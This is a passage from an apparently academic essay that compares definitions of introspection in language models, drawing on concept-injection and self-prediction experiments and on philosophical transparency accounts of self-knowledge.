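Binder and colleagues define introspection as acquiring knowledge that comes from internal states and that the training data neither contains nor implies, which is why they compare a model with a stronger one that has the same training data. "The second digit of 9 × 4 is 6" is not introspective, because many models can derive it. Nor is "I am GPT-4o", which probably comes from the model's training data or prompt. "Togo" qualifies if a stronger model with the same data would answer differently. The definition excludes certain sources of knowledge but doesn't specify a process, so a model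 can meet it by ignoring the wrapper. It also makes the result depend on other models. If a stronger model with the same data came to predict "Togo", the original model would no longer count as introspecting, even though it hadn't changed.

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, propose a "lightweight" definition under which a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. After writing a poem about elephants, Google's Gemini claimed to have read it aloud several times, which it cannot do. They conclude that it was imitating how people describe writing, so the report isn't introspective. A Gemini model running at a low temperature also judged from its own responses that its temperature was relatively low. They count this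 as introspection because the temperature affected the text, which affected the report. The report "Togo" also meets the definition if we count the model's tendency to say "Togo" as an internal mechanism, since the same parameters produce the tendency and the report.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, think the lightweight definition of introspection is too easy to meet. If an experimenter takes a feverish person's temperature while they sleep and shows them the thermometer when they wake, they can correctly report the fever. The fever caused the report, but reading a thermometer isn't introspection. Song and colleagues require a process that gives information about the AI's internal states more reliably than any process that uses the same amount of computation or less and is available to a third party without special knowledge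 of the situation. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) calls this the "thicker" definition and the lightweight one "thin".

"Togo" fails the thicker definition because a third party can send the direct prompt to the model and read the response. The direct prompt is shorter than the wrapped one, so this takes slightly less computation, and it is never wrong apart from noise. For the same reason, no method of predicting a one-word response can pass, not even a perfect internal simulation. Song, Lederman and colleagues nevertheless cite the work of Binder's group as evidence of privileged self-access in fine-tuned models. That work compared a model with other models that tried to predict it, not with someone who runs it. The thicker definition is more useful for long responses. A model that could tell in one token whether its 2,000-word film review would be negative would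 save an outsider from having to generate the review.

They also repeated the temperature task with four models from the GPT-4 and Gemini families, asking for factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (video game creatures). Every model nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. When the models judged the temperature behind a finished sentence, they did no better on their own sentences than on other models', and no better than chance. This is good evidence that the reports were based on the style of the text. But temperature is an awkward test of privileged access, because the program applies it only after the network has calculated its logits. To detect it internally, a model would have to register that it had assigned low probabilities to the sampled words.

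Singh and colleagues say introspection requires both privileged access and a second-order computation, one that uses representations of the model's own first-order representations. They compare this with reflection in programming, where a program can obtain descriptions of the values in its memory and act on those descriptions, as well as use the values themselves. A language model that classifies a film review as positive uses its hidden states, but that alone would not count as introspection.

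"Togo" meets the definition's first condition, because an observer can't work it out from the prompt. It doesn't meet the second, because the model has represented a country rather than one of its own internal states. The same is true if the model reached the answer by simulating itself, so whether models simulate themselves or ignore the wrapper doesn't affect whether their answers meet this definition.

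Some of these results change when the response is one that any model would give, such as "Canberra" for the capital of Australia:

| What the definition requires | Is "Togo" introspective? | Is "Canberra" introspective? |
|---|---|---|
| A source other than the training data | Yes | No |
| A causal link from state to report | Yes | Yes |
| More reliability than any equally cheap outside method | No | No |
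| Privileged access and a second-order computation | No, it has only the access | No, it has neither |

### Modelling oneself and being aware of one's processing

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic sets four criteria for a model's description of its internal state:

- Accuracy: the description is true.
- Grounding: if the state were different, the description would be different too.
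- Internality: the state influences the description inside the network, not through text that the model has already written.
- Metacognitive representation: the model registers a fact about its own state before or while it reports it, and doesn't merely put the state into words.

These criteria separate having a correct model of oneself from being aware of one's own processing. A language model that describes itself as a transformer is right, but it may say this only because its developers trained it to, without detecting anything about what is happening inside it.

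Lindsey's example of a failure to meet the last criterion closely resembles the country case. Suppose researchers ask a model what it is thinking about while stimulating neurons that make it likely to say "love". The model begins with "I am thinking about", as anyone would, and then says "love" because of the stimulation. The report is true and has an internal cause, but the model did not recognise its own state before saying the word. Likewise, a model can begin with "I would say" and then produce the country that the list makes most likely.

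An experiment that Singh and colleagues review is harder to classify. Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o to make choices, such as which condo to buy, for 100 imaginary people. Each person had five randomly chosen weights for the features of the options, and these weights never appeared in the training data. When GPT-4o was asked to state the weights, its reports correlated at 0.54 with those that drove its choices. Without the fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.10, so common sense about people's preferences doesn't explain the result. But fine-tuning may also have stored facts about these preferences, which the model could retrieve without monitoring its decisions as it made them.

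The question "What would you say?" has a similar limit. It concerns a hypothetical run, so the only current processing the model could be aware of is whatever it does to answer. A correct prediction is therefore mainly evidence that the model can model itself.

Lindsey tested models' awareness of the current run with concept injection. Lindsey recorded the activations associated with a concept, such as text in capital letters, and added them to the model's activations while asking whether it detected an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, before writing anything that could have revealed it.

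Singh and colleagues ran a version of this test on open models and added trials in which only the prompt pushed the model towards a concept, for example by telling it that it was obsessed with that concept. Models that had reproduced Lindsey's result often reported an injection on these trials too. They may have detected that something was unusual without detecting that someone had altered their activations.

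### Knowing one's mind by answering the question

The argument that "Togo" isn't introspection assumes that answering the quoted question is a poor substitute for looking inward. But some philosophers think people find out what they believe in much the same way, by thinking about the world and not about their own minds. Gareth Evans observed that when someone asks him whether he thinks there will be a third world war, he considers exactly what he would consider if asked whether there will be one. Gertler (2011), in *Self-Knowledge and the Transparency of Belief*, explains that beliefs are called transparent because we look through them at what they are about. The Blog of the APA's *Seeing Through Ourselves* (2025) describes transparency accounts as some of the more promising explanations of self-knowledge to emerge in the last two decades.

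Alex Byrne develops Evans's remark into a theory in his part of Byrne and Boyle's *Self-Knowledge and Transparency* (2011). A person who has concluded that there will be a war makes one further inference:

p, therefore I believe that p.

Anyone who reasons like this reaches a true conclusion, even though the argument looks terrible. The fact that there will be a war is no evidence that I believe there will be, but you can't infer anything from a premise without believing it. The conclusion is therefore true even when the premise is false. In an example that Byrne borrows, someone believes a fortune-teller's promise that they will meet a beautiful stranger. They are right that they believe it, even if there is no stranger.

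Byrne says this explains two features of self-knowledge. We have privileged access to our own minds, meaning we are more likely to know our own mental states than other people's, because the inference always gives a true result. We also have peculiar access, a way of knowing that doesn't work on anyone else, because "p, therefore André believes that p" will often be wrong. The GPT-4o trained on Llama's responses still matched its own responses better than Llama's, so it may have been making roughly the same mistake about Llama.

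On this view, a model that answers the quoted question is using an ordinary way of finding out what one thinks. If it mistakenly treats Sydney as the capital of Australia, it will correctly predict that it would say "Sydney", just as the believer in the fortune-teller is right about their own belief.

The comparison is weaker than it looks, though. Byrne's method has two steps, and a model that ignores the wrapper may take only the first, reaching p without forming any belief about itself. A model that outputs "I would say Togo" appears to take the second step, but "I would say" could be a stock phrase. Singh and colleagues set Byrne's account aside. They consider it easier to satisfy and think it isn't what people have in mind when they claim models have introspective awareness.

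Byrne's guarantee also doesn't carry over to separate runs. A person's conclusion can't be wrong, because they hold the belief while they draw it. A model produces a country during the wrapped run, but its claim is about the direct run. If it produces "Honduras" in one and "Togo" in the other, its claim is false even though it used the same method as the person. The method is only as reliable as the model's answers are stable between the two contexts, which the experimenter measures by comparing the distributions.

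Gertler objects that the method can create the belief it is supposed to reveal. She compares it to checking whether your toes are wiggling by wiggling them. You will be right, but you won't have found out whether they were wiggling before you checked. The objection matters less for the country prompt, because the question is what the model would say if asked, not what it already thought.

Gertler also discusses a closer case. Most adults have never considered whether there are bicycles on the moon but would immediately say no. They can discover this about themselves by considering the question, as long as they use only evidence they already have. The equivalent condition for a model is that the wrapper adds nothing that would change its answer. "If you were asked" probably meets this condition, but "If a safety inspector asked you" may not.

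Barnett (2014), in *Inferential Justification and the Transparency of Belief*, grants that the inference reliably produces true beliefs about oneself but denies that it justifies them. Reliability is enough for an operator who wants to predict a model, but if Barnett is right, it isn't enough to show that the model knows its own mind.

### From a match to self-knowledge

Anyone who takes a match as evidence of self-knowledge is relying on an argument like this:

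1. The match isn't due to chance or to the model's responses being common ones.
2. The reply to the wrapped prompt is a claim about the model's own response.
3. The claim is true because of whatever makes the model respond as it does.
4. An outsider with the same evidence could not have predicted the response as well.
5. A true claim that a model reaches in this way is self-knowledge.

A match can arise by chance or because the response is common, but experimenters can account for both by using baselines and prompts on which the model reliably differs from other models.

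It is harder to show that the reply is a claim about the model. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* points out that others wrote most of the text a model learns from, so "I" in that text rarely refers to the model. If a model continues a Reddit thread in which a user describes introspecting, we wouldn't expect the continuation to describe the model's own internal states. It isn't clear why this should change when the speaker is an "assistant".

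One reply is that the model, unlike the Reddit user, produces the assistant's text. If it has learned to predict what the assistant would say, it is predicting text that it will generate, and its predictions can be right or wrong whether or not it identifies with the assistant. But a novelist can also know exactly what a character would say, and we wouldn't call that self-knowledge, so we still need a reason to apply the term to the model.

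The claim might also be true by coincidence, because the model described a typical assistant and happens to be typical. The behaviour-change test is evidence against this for GPT-4o, because its predictions fitted its new responses better than its old ones. A model that merely answers the quoted question would also pass this test, but it would still meet the premise, which only requires that the response and the claim have a common cause.

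An outsider who can run the direct prompt can predict the model's response as well as the model can, and sometimes a similar model can too. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter standard. A model has strict privileged access to a quantity if it can recover the quantity because its internal states encode it, but an observer who knows only its input and output texts can't do so reliably. A model can't have this kind of access to its response to a direct prompt once the observer has seen the response, because the response is itself an output text.

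Aoki and colleagues therefore chose a target that never appears in the text, which an experiment must do to keep an observer from working out the answer. They told a model to repeat one fixed sentence and maximise a score, without explaining that the score came from a probe on its activations. In 50-turn sessions with four open models and three datasets, any control the models had over the score was small and inconsistent. The experiment tested whether the models could control their internal states, not whether they could report them, so it doesn't rule out that they could have reported something about these states. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) says that privileged access in language models is still debated and that its own results don't settle the question.

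A defender of self-knowledge could also drop the premise that a model must predict itself better than every outsider can. Privileged access requires this, but knowledge does not obviously require it. If a close friend can predict what I will order in a restaurant as well as I can, I still know what I will order. The argument would then support the weaker conclusion that the model has true information about itself that others can get too. That is enough for many practical purposes, though the operator could also get the information from another source.

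Whether the last premise holds depends on the definition used. Singh and colleagues would reject it, because the same correct answer could come from a first-order computation. They compare this to a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the size of a hidden state passes a threshold. Such a rule could be very reliable without monitoring anything as a state of its own. A follower of Byrne could answer that people don't inspect their beliefs as such either, yet we still say they know what they believe. I doubt that more behavioural data would end this disagreement, because both sides expect the same answers from the model. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) likewise concludes that introspection is often hard to establish from accurate behaviour alone, and calls for evidence about the mechanism.

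### From a mismatch to a lack of self-knowledge

A mismatch shows that a model lacks self-knowledge only if the model understood the question, tried to answer it, and failed because it lacked information about itself.

A model may have misunderstood the question. When Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini to estimate its sampling temperature, it sometimes took this to mean body temperature and replied that it had none. Because it misread the word, those replies aren't evidence of how much it can detect about its settings. A model can also misunderstand a wrapped prompt in a less obvious way. For example, a model that usually names Sydney as Australia's capital might treat the wrapped prompt as a second chance to give the right answer.

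Someone who still thinks a mismatch shows a lack of self-knowledge can test this by asking the question in several wordings. If the model correctly predicts what a fictional assistant with known habits would say, it can answer this kind of question, so a mismatch that persists in its predictions about itself is harder to explain as a misunderstanding of the question.

The model may instead have learned to deny that it can answer. In most of its replies to the simple question, Gemini denied having a sampling temperature, while acknowledging that "traditional language models" have one. When Comșa and Shanahan told it that it was a language model and had this parameter, it gave a correct estimate at a low temperature but again denied having the parameter at a high one. Such a denial is weak evidence about what the model can report, because one extra sentence can remove it.

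Lindsey found that training had a similar effect in older Claude models. Some tended to decline introspective exercises, and variants of the same base models that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals did better. Ackerman also suspects that post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, plays a role, because models with similar capabilities performed differently in his tests.

Fine-tuning can remove the habit of denying, but it may also create the ability the experimenter is trying to detect. For this reason, Singh and colleagues study models without such fine-tuning. A possible compromise would be to fine-tune the model only on hypothetical questions about fictional assistants. This would teach it to answer such questions without giving it examples of its own behaviour. If its self-predictions then improved, habit would explain at least part of the earlier mismatch.

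The model may also behave differently in the two contexts. A calm person who imagines an argument may sincerely predict a polite reply and then shout when the argument happens. In the same way, a model might favour "Honduras" whenever the list is inside quotation marks and "Togo" when it isn't. If it predicts its own answer by answering the quoted question, it will output "Honduras", which is its true preference in the wrapped context but not its answer when asked directly. A neutral wrapper can reveal this, because the model should output "Honduras" there too.

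The effect of quotation marks explains the mismatch, but the prediction is still wrong. The question was about the direct context, and a model with good self-knowledge would allow for that effect. The mismatch therefore shows that the model lacks knowledge of how its response depends on context. It might still be good at reporting which answer it currently favours.

Even a clear failure at this task is weak evidence about other kinds of self-knowledge. In Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, two of the introspective behaviours that Lindsey tested were most sensitive to changes about two-thirds of the way through the network. A third, noticing that someone else had put words into the model's reply, was most sensitive at an earlier layer. This suggests that these behaviours rely on different mechanisms, and that a model could have one without the others. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* makes a similar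 argument about success: a model trained to count how often researchers had duplicated one of its internal states could become excellent at that and still be unable to say which country it would name.
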